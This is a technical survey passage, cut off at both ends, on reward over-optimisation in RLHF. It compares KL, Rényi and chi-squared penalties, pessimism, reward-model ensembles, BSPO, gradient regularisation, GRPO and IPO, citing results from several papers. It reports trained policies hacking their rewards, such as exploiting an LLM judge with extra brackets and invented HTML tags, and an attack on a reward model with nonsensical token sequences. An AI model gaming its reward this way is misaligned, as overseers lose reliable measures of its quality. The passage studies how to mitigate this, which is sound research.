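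In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did produce heavier tails, by training a small policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They fed the policy's token IDs straight into the reward model, without the prompt. The same IDs stand for different text in the two models, so the policy could find nonsensical sequences that scored highly. With a KL penalty, the rewards of the policy's outputs had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Ordinary RLHF doesn't give a policy this access, but the experiment shows that rewards with light tails in sampled text can still have heavy tails under deliberate search.

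Fixing the KL divergence instead of β may not help. Some RLHF systems adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues argue informally that a policy at this limit can still raise its average reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and can offset the added divergence by letting the quality of its other responses fall. They expect quality to return to about its starting level. Bounding the reward prevents the catastrophic case, and IPO does this by using a probability as its reward. However, clipping rewards is a problem when large true rewards matter. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

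### A Rényi penalty

The construction is cheap because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, and a logarithm grows slowly. The Rényi divergence of order α averages a power of the ratio first and takes the logarithm afterwards:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

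Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. With α = 2, the policy with a threshold of 1,000 has a Rényi divergence of 11.5 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. For the policy with a threshold of 100,000, the figures are 16.1 and 0.0024 nats. Unlike KL divergence, Rényi divergence therefore increases here as the policy moves to rarer responses.

Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the increase in average proxy reward, provided that the reward is sub-Weibull under the reference policy. This means that the probability of landing more than t from the average is at most 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. A normal distribution has θ = 2, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. For a divergence D, the limit grows roughly as D^(1/θ), so it loosens quickly as tails get heavier. Power laws such as 1/t³ are too heavy for the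 theorem. For α = 2, though, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a cruder limit that needs only a finite variance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}(r) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(r) \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{e^{D_2}-1}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. Both results limit how far the proxy reward can inflate. Neither shows that quality improves.

Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against a small proxy reward model, using a stronger reward model as the gold standard. The proxy scores were light-tailed, so the team made them heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. The gold reward then rose and collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. In the token attack, a separate reward model's rating of the decoded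 text also rose and then fell with KL, but reached a plateau with Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4.

These tests don't separate the form of the penalty from its strength. Every run used β = 1, and Rényi divergence never decreases as α increases, so a higher α penalised the same policy at least as heavily. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented some of the collapse. The experiments are also stress tests, since the team had to distort the rewards or attack the reward model to produce the heavy tails.

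### Coverage

Rare responses cause trouble even when rewards are bounded, because the preference data contain few examples of them. Coverage describes how well the data represent the responses that a policy would produce. When the preference pairs come from the reference policy, a common measure is the coverage coefficient

$$K(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

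The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy, and larger values mean worse coverage. In the three-response example, it is about 2 for a policy that always answers A and 1,000 for one that always answers C.

The coefficient matters because it limits how much larger the reward model's errors can be on a new policy's responses. If e is the error in a score, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \;\le\; \sqrt{K(\pi)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(e^2)}$$

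The reward model's only error in the example is the 3 points on C, so its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is 0.095. The inequality limits the average error to 0.13 for the policy that always answers A. For the policy that always answers C, the limit is 31.6 × 0.095 = 3, which equals that policy's actual error.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that KL divergence is not sensitive enough to this danger. Always answering C has a coverage coefficient 500 times larger than always answering A, but a KL divergence only 10 times larger (6.9 nats compared with 0.69).

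Their main example has four responses and n preference pairs. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe response with a true reward of ½. It gives two other responses with probability 1/(2n) each. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. However large n is, there is at least a 6% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The learner then has to guess which of the two is better, and may choose the wrong one.

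After a wrong guess, a KL-penalised policy with β below 1/(2 log n) produces the worthless rare response at least as often as the safe one. With 1,000 pairs, that threshold is about 0.07. A larger β avoids the mistake but also stops the policy from acting on rewards that the data establish. In an extended version with two prompts, Huang and colleagues prove that no β solves both problems. DPO's loss in true reward shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, while the loss of a method with a different penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 pairs cuts 1/√n by 90% but 1/log n by only about 33%.

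### The chi-squared penalty

The alternative is to penalise the coverage coefficient, K(π), directly. Huang and colleagues call this chi-squared regularisation because the coefficient equals the chi-squared divergence up to a constant shift and scale. Maximising average reward minus βK(π) multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows linearly with the score, whereas a KL penalty makes that factor grow exponentially.

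In the three-response example, this penalty gives an expected true quality of 0.99 at β = 0.25, compared with 0.14 under the KL penalty. Expected true quality is 0.62 at β = 1, 0.75 at β = 0.5 and still 0.90 at β = 0.01. C takes over completely only at about β = 0.001. This penalty helps so much because C is rare. If C were as common as A and B, its coverage would be good and this penalty would give little protection.

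χPO, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, χPO uses the ratio plus its logarithm, which amounts to a chi-squared penalty combined with a KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy can then raise a response's probability by a factor of roughly 1 + R/β at most, whereas KL alone allows factors of up to exp(R/β). For R = 3 and β = 0.25, those limits are about 13 and 163,000.

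Their theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π′. With probability at least 1 − δ and a suitable β, the trained policy's shortfall in true reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{K(\pi')\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and V limits the reward differences those policies imply. The key term is K(π′), the coverage of the single comparison policy π′. Guarantees for DPO and similar methods depend instead on the worst-covered policy that training might produce. Given enough data, χPO is therefore guaranteed to come close to any policy that the reference policy covers well, even if the reference policy covers many others badly.

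The theorem assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a bounded true reward, and that the model can represent the optimal policy. The best β depends on the coverage of π′, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose it from data alone. At R = 3 the factor e^(2R) is about 400, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the shortfall shrinks with more data than for predicting its size. It also assumes that the labels reflect true quality, so it does not protect against a bias that all labellers share.

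The Bradley-Terry assumption is also essential. Without it, Huang and colleagues seek a policy that no other policy can be expected to beat, and prove that no offline method can guarantee finding one from single-policy coverage. This result doesn't directly apply to IPO, which drops the same assumption but measures success against a fixed opponent.

They tested χPO on the Reddit summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o compared its summaries with the human-written ones for 512 posts, and the table averages three training runs:

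| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, χPO and DPO are practically equal. χPO's advantage appears when training is long or the penalty is weak, the conditions where over-optimisation is worst. Even so, χPO lost about 8 points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05. The tested version of χPO also differed from the one in the theorem. It had two extra parameters, tuned with a small search, that DPO did not have.

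The experiment had no PPO or IPO runs. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a version with an explicit reward model, which PPO could optimise, but they did not test that version. The choice of penalty is therefore partly separate from the choice between PPO and a direct alignment method.

### Changing the scores instead

KL regularisation can also have a single-policy guarantee if the scores allow for uncertainty. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) subtracts an amount from each estimated reward before applying the KL penalty, and subtracts more where the data are less informative. In the simplest setting the amount is proportional to 1/√π_ref, so if it is 0.14 for A and B in the three-response example, it is 3.2 for C. C's score then falls from 3 to −0.2, below A's adjusted score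 of 0.86, and lowering β now favours A.

With this approach, called pessimism, the amount of data needed depends only on how well the data cover the optimal policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a related result for KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the new one. Neither result contradicts Huang and colleagues, whose negative example uses the fitted scores without a deduction. Huang and colleagues also measure success differently. They count only true reward, while Zhao and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from it, which gives a policy credit for staying close to the reference.

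Pessimism is hard to apply to language models because developers cannot count how often each possible response occurs and must estimate the uncertainty another way. Too much pessimism can also lower the gold reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet tested a robust method that judges each policy by the least favourable reward function within a set distance of the learned one. Its gold reward peaked at 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO. A less pessimistic variant compares each policy with the best one available under the same reward function, so it also penalises missed improvements. It reached 1.43 without an explicit KL penalty.

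## How does PPO use the penalty, and what keeps it from exploiting the reward model?

PPO only approaches the optimum of the penalised objective, through many small updates. The algorithm, as well as β, therefore affects how close a run gets to that optimum and which of the reward model's errors it encounters on the way.

### One PPO step

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, set out the whole procedure for language models. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores each finished response. PPO then gives every token its own reward, which is the KL penalty for that token. The last token also gets the reward model's score:

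$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is the last token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} is the text before it. Over a whole response, the log ratios add up to log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), whose average is the KL divergence. The log ratio is negative for a token that the policy now produces less often than the reference does, so that token gets a small bonus instead of a penalty.

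Next, PPO works out which tokens helped. A value model, which is another network trained alongside the policy, predicts at each point in the response how much reward is still to come. Write V_t for its prediction just before token t. With no discounting of later rewards, the advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

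Each δ measures how much better or worse the result at one token was than the value model predicted. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the δs of later tokens count towards a token's credit.

Suppose a response has three tokens and a score of 1.5, with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.95:

| Token | Probability under the policy | Probability under the reference | Reward | Predicted value before the token | Advantage |
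|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.07 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.46 | 0.9 | 0.56 |

The policy is three times as likely as the reference to write this response, so the penalty subtracts 0.1 × log 3 = 0.11 from its score. The predicted value falls from 1.2 to 0.9 after the second token, but the token's advantage is still positive because the finished response scores well above that prediction.

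Finally, PPO updates the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. It maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where π_old is the policy that wrote the batch. With ε = 0.2, the setting that Dai and colleagues used, the first token's probability can rise from 0.6 to 0.72 before the objective stops rewarding any further increase. A token with a negative advantage gets no further push once its probability has fallen by 20%. If an update has moved a token the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so training can still correct the mistake. PPO also trains the value model on the rewards it observed, then discards the batch and samples a new one.

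A response that the reward model scores too highly can do lasting damage. The value model learns to predict a high reward after similar openings, so PPO starts to reinforce the tokens that lead to them.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the one that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference policy, which normally stays fixed for the whole run. They are easy to confuse because both discourage large changes.

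Clipping only considers how much a token's probability has changed since the start of the current batch. A token whose probability grows by 20% in each batch becomes 1,000 times more likely after 38 batches without clipping ever taking effect, and PPO runs can be much longer than that. The KL penalty grows with the total change from the reference. With β = 0.1, it subtracts 0.69 points each time the policy uses a token that is 1,000 times more likely than under the reference. Even within a batch, clipping isn't a strict limit, since all tokens share the same network weights and an update aimed at one token also shifts others.

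Gao and colleagues set β to zero in most of their experiments, which left clipping as the main restraint on the policy. They point out that clipping also slows the policy's drift from its starting point, because it limits the size of each update. To their surprise, this slowing seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

### Is the penalty more than early stopping?

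Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by running PPO with several values of β, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. They plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence from the initial policy. All the runs followed the same curve, and a larger β only made a run level off at a smaller divergence, much like stopping an unpenalised run early.

However, PPO reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence when it used the penalty. This is expected in theory, because the optimum of the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL divergence. The penalty therefore also makes the policy exploit the proxy's errors more at a given divergence.

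If this result holds generally, the penalty gives a developer little that saving checkpoints wouldn't. Either way, the developer has to choose β or the stopping point using a better measure of quality than the proxy. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

But some evidence suggests that a KL penalty can do more than set a stopping point. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to follow instructions, and stopped every run early according to its win rate during training. A tuned KL penalty still improved the final win rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over no penalty, perhaps by keeping training stable enough to reach better policies. They used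 a variant of GRPO instead of PPO and didn't compare policies at equal divergence, so this result doesn't strictly conflict with the earlier one.

### Ensembles of reward models

Pessimism about uncertain scores requires an estimate of the uncertainty, which an ensemble of reward models can provide. Separately trained models may disagree about unfamiliar responses, and the policy can't exploit one model's mistake if the reward also depends on the other models' scores.

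*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests this with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, small proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In the more realistic version, the team flipped 25% of the labels to mimic human labellers, who disagree at about that rate. The team trained five proxy models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), or the average minus λ times the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation; this λ is unrelated to the one in PPO's advantages).

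Suppose four of the models score a response at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the fifth scores it at 3.0. The average is 1.40, so the policy still benefits from the fifth model's error. The lowest score is 0.90, and the uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 1.08.

With PPO and no KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensemble rewards reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, and the policy then learned much less. The ensembles also matched or beat a single reward model at every β tested. They still helped when the reward models were almost as large as the policy, so the benefit isn't limited to very small reward models.

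This method is limited because models with the same architecture and training data tend to make the same mistakes. If all five overrate long answers, even the lowest score is too high. Dai and colleagues found that four-model ensembles did not prevent over-optimisation in their synthetic experiments, although a worst-case ensemble resisted it fairly well when they used GPT-4o as the judge.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an opponent who may shift weight towards the pessimistic models in the ensemble, but pays a cost c for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The lowest total that the opponent can achieve is

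$$\tilde r = -c\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/c}\Big)$$

for k models with scores r_i. When c is very large, the opponent can't afford to change the weights and the formula gives the average. As c approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, it gives the average minus the variance divided by 2c, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2c). For the five scores above, the formula gives 1.19 at c = 1 and 1.00 at c = 0.1.

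The formula also shows that the variance rule can give a score far below any ensemble member's prediction. At c = 0.1, for example, λ is 5 and the combined score is −1.82. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting c equal to β by default, which would leave one fewer parameter to tune, though they acknowledge that the two need not be equal. With β = 0.01, λ would be 50, whereas 0.5 worked best for best-of-n in the ensemble experiments. With only five models, the variance estimate is also typically off by about 70%.

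They also warn that uncertainty raises the score under the Bayesian reading of RLHF. Averaging the evidence term exp(r/β) over an uncertain reward gives the same formula with the signs reversed. The five-model example would get 1.82 at c = 1, more than its average. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no training runs.

### Staying within the reward model's data

Both the KL penalty and the ensembles also affect responses that the reward model scores accurately. Dai and colleagues designed behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) to penalise only unfamiliar responses. They gave the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in the reward model's training data. If that output gives a token a probability below 1 in 10,000, they treat the token as unsupported and set its value to −15, lower than any value a real response could have. PPO then learns to avoid unsupported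 tokens, while supported ones keep their ordinary values.

One test of whether unsupported tokens are a useful warning sign compared responses from PPO training with responses from the initial policy. In one run, the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 76% of pairs when the PPO response contained only supported tokens, but on 58% when it contained unsupported ones. In two repeats with other random seeds, the gaps were 9 and 16 points. As PPO continued, more of its responses contained unsupported tokens.

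The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. The gold reward rose throughout training with BSPO but eventually fell with most of the alternatives. With a plain KL penalty, it began to fall at smaller divergences from the reference policy than BSPO reached without a decline. Divergence from the reference policy therefore seems to be a poor guide to where the reward model is reliable.

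Dai and colleagues also trained a reward model on real preference data and had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies with the initial one. Their standard PPO had no KL penalty:

| Method | Win rate against the initial policy, step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with a worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The proxy reward rose for all three methods. In a direct comparison at step 158, BSPO beat PPO 63% of the time.

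A separate comparison in the same paper included DPO, which won 66% of the time against the initial policy and 62% against PPO without a KL penalty, but only 26% against BSPO, a version of the same reinforcement learning algorithm. When an experiment finds that PPO over-optimises more than a method without a reward model, it therefore matters a great deal whether that PPO had any protection.

BSPO can't correct errors on familiar text. For example, if the labellers liked flattery, flattering phrases appear in the data and count as supported. The cut-off also has to be chosen with some care, because training improved more slowly when Dai and colleagues made it ten times higher or a thousand times lower.

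### Flat maxima and moving references

Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that exploits tend to be fragile. A policy that scores well through one odd arrangement of brackets loses its reward if its weights change slightly, whereas a policy that gives good answers should be less sensitive. They therefore penalise the squared length of the policy gradient, which pushes training towards flat regions, where small changes in the weights have little effect on the reward. The method estimates this penalty by computing the gradient twice, at the current weights and at slightly shifted ones. In one of their experiments, this lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

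They tuned each method separately for the instruction-following task. GPT-4.1 Nano compared the policies' answers with reference answers:

| Method | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

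Gradient regularisation has only a small advantage over a KL penalty for the two smaller policies. The advantage was larger when the reward model was less accurate, as expected if the method works by avoiding the reward model's errors. The supporting theory is weaker than the results, because it assumes continuous actions, while language models choose discrete tokens, and it doesn't cover errors in flat regions. A reward model that consistently overrates long answers may create a broad, flat region of bad policies, and gradient regularisation could steer training into it.

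Reference resets periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy, so the KL penalty no longer holds the policy to its original starting point. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. Solving the penalised objective once gives π₁ ∝ π_ref exp(r/β). Solving it again with π₁ as the reference gives π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r/β) = π_ref exp(2r/β), which is the optimum for the original reference with β halved. After many resets, the penalty would do little to keep the policy near the original reference.

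Resets worked better than a weaker penalty. On the Reddit summarisation task, they raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy from 62.2% to 78.1%, as measured by a gold reward model, and none of the fixed β values Ackermann and colleagues tried did as well. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy from another model family improved from 54.1% to 70.2%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter policy from that family did not improve. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so the result depends on the route it takes. After each reset, the gradient was large at first and then shrank, and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell with it. Resets barely changed the results of DPO, and Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

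*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different argument for resets. It proves that a KL penalty towards a fixed reference can fail to preserve good responses during training. In its example, the initial policy gives the best response at least one time in six. Exact gradient steps can then make that response exponentially rare while the average reward rises, and recovery takes exponentially many steps.

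The KL penalty does little to stop the policy from losing good responses, because it averages over the responses the policy still produces. Suppose a policy drops a response that had a probability of one in six and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The divergence is log 1.2, or 0.18 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.018 points, even if the lost response was the best one. A much larger β would protect the response but would also keep the policy from getting close to the maximum reward. The theorem defines success by the same reward that training maximises, so it assumes that the reward is correct. It concerns the loss of good responses during training, which can happen even without scoring errors to exploit.

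### Updating the reward model along with the policy

Collecting new human labels during training helps, but it is slow and expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a cheaper substitute called R2M. Its reward model takes as input both the response text and the policy's hidden states (the network's internal activations). After each policy update, R2M forms a preference pair from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, then trains a small part of the reward model on these pairs.

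With an 8-billion-parameter policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 29.5% to 35.6% with GRPO, and from 28.4% to 34.5% with RLOO, a similar algorithm. In the RLOO runs, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 78.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the RLOO win rate to 25.4%, so the improvement depended on information from the policy.

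It is less clear that R2M prevents over-optimisation. It labels new data using its own scores, so if it overrates a response, it may label that response the winner and reinforce the error. The team compared final win rates and did not track a gold reward through training. Higher win rates could mean that R2M delays the decline, or just that a better reward model produces a better policy.

### GRPO and training without the KL term

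GRPO and similar methods have replaced PPO in much current training, and most of the 2026 experiments above used them. GRPO has no value model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and every token in a response gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and its original version also has a KL penalty.

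The change doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the reward model. Dividing by the standard deviation can make noise more harmful, since scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02 produce the same advantages as 1, 2, 2 and 3. The variant that Ackermann and colleagues used leaves this division out. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on robust training, ordinary GRPO reached a peak gold reward of 1.27, compared with 1.20 for PPO, a small difference next to those that ensembles or BSPO made.

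Some developers of reasoning models now omit the KL term. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams did so for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept the term to stabilise training. A rule-based reward comes from a program that, for example, compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Because the program doesn't extrapolate from preference data, it is as accurate on unusual responses as on familiar ones, and moving away from the reference policy doesn't make the reward less reliable. When reward and quality are the same, their covariance in the formulas for the optimal policy is a variance, which can't be negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers quality.

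A learned reward offers no such assurance. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with either a rule-based reward or a score from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The table shows the accuracy on test problems:

| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
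| Rule-based | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty made no real difference to the larger policy and limited the smaller one's improvement. When the judge supplied the reward, training the larger policy without a penalty almost destroyed its ability to solve the problems. The judge had the correct answer to every problem, but policies trained without a penalty learned to exploit it by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

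Rule-based rewards are safer, but they can still miss part of what developers want. The GSM8K reward also gave credit for correct formatting, and without regularisation the smaller policy concentrated on formatting, which was easier. On a harder set of maths problems, also without regularisation, accuracy in the most difficult categories peaked at 15.2% after 250 steps and fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy in the easiest categories rose from 87.0% to 87.9%.

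## How does IPO work, and what does it change?

PPO can maximise any reward, so the protections described above mostly adjust the learned score or the policy updates. IPO instead changes the quantity to maximise. Azar and colleagues traced DPO's overfitting to the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns near-certain preferences into very large reward gaps. They replaced the reward with the probability that a response is preferred, which cannot exceed 1.

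### A general objective

Write p(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a labeller prefers y to y′, leaving out the prompt for brevity. Azar and colleagues define a whole family of objectives:

$$J_\Psi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\,\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The objective compares the policy's response y with a response y′ drawn from a fixed distribution μ, usually the one that produced the responses in the preference data. The function Ψ converts the probability that y is preferred to y′ into a score for the policy. Ψ can be any function that never decreases.

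If the Bradley-Terry model holds, setting Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of q, gives the same optimal policy as standard RLHF, and hence as DPO. The log-odds undo the model's sigmoid and leave r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

Log-odds have no upper limit. They are 0 at a win probability of 50%, 0.41 at 60%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. An objective that maximises log-odds rewards going from 99% to 99.3% about as much as going from 50% to 60%, although the first change affects only 3 comparisons in 1,000.

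### When a preference always holds

If labellers always prefer y to y′, the log-odds of that preference are infinite, so the Bradley-Terry model can represent it only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), so the probability of y′ relative to y falls to zero for any finite β.

Small samples of labels are often unanimous, even though people's real preferences rarely are. If 80% of people prefer y, three labellers will all choose y about half the time. With a single label, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, point out that preference datasets usually have one label per pair, or at most a few. A larger β can then slow DPO's approach to the extreme solution, but it can't change that solution. In the 80% example, a single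 labeller will choose the worse response one time in five, and DPO's optimum then never produces the better one.

The following quantity helps to show what happens during training:

$$h(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}$$

Let h be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of the preferred response over the other one, so h starts at zero. DPO's loss on a pair is −log σ(βh). This loss falls as h grows and never reaches a minimum, so training always pushes h upwards.

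But the push weakens as βh grows. When βh reaches 5, the push is about 1% as strong as at the start, and most runs stop long before h becomes extreme. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute DPO's practical success partly to limits such as early stopping, weight decay and the network's finite capacity. They also prove that DPO's solution can differ from the RLHF objective's under such limits. A DPO policy may therefore stay near the reference policy because of its training schedule rather than β.

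### Bounding the reward

IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, the identity function that gives the method its name. Write p(y ≻ μ) for the probability that y beats a random opponent from μ. The objective is now the average of p(y ≻ μ) over the policy's responses, minus the same KL penalty as before. Its optimum has the familiar form, with the win probability in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y\succ\mu)}{\beta}\right)$$

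Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so training can raise the odds of one response against another by a factor of at most exp(1/β). This limit is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so it is loose when β is small. It holds even if the labels in the dataset are all unanimous.

With one label per pair, β therefore still controls how close IPO stays to the reference policy. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's exact solution in this case ignores the reference policy at every β, while IPO's moves steadily away from it as β falls. At very small β, IPO puts all its probability on a single favourite response.

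IPO can also handle preferences that form a cycle, which no set of scores can represent. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three are equally common opponents, they have the same probability of winning, so IPO does not favour any of them.

### From the objective to a loss

Maximising this objective with reinforcement learning would require estimating the win probabilities, so Azar and colleagues derived a loss that works directly on preference pairs.

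Taking logarithms of the optimum and comparing two responses gives

$$h^*(y,y') = \frac{p(y\succ\mu) - p(y'\succ\mu)}{\beta}$$

One could train a policy by minimising the squared difference between its h and this target, averaged over pairs of responses from μ. But nobody knows p(y ≻ μ). The data contain only labels, I(y, y′), which equal 1 if the labeller preferred y and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues prove that I can replace the difference in win probabilities without changing the best policy:

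$$\mathbb{E}\left(h - \frac{p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu)}{\beta}\right)^2 = \mathbb{E}\left(h - \frac{I(y,y')}{\beta}\right)^2 + \text{constant}$$

This isn't obvious, because the two targets can differ for a given pair. For example, if there are only two responses, both equally common, and one always beats the other, the winner's label against the loser is 1. The winner's probability of beating a random opponent is 0.75, since half of its opponents are copies of itself and count as ties. The loser's is 0.25, so the difference is 0.5.

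The two sides agree once we average over all pairs. Expanding the squares leaves one term that depends on both the policy and the target: the average of h times the target. Let u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h = u(y) − u(y′). Leaving out the common factor 1/β, the version with labels gives

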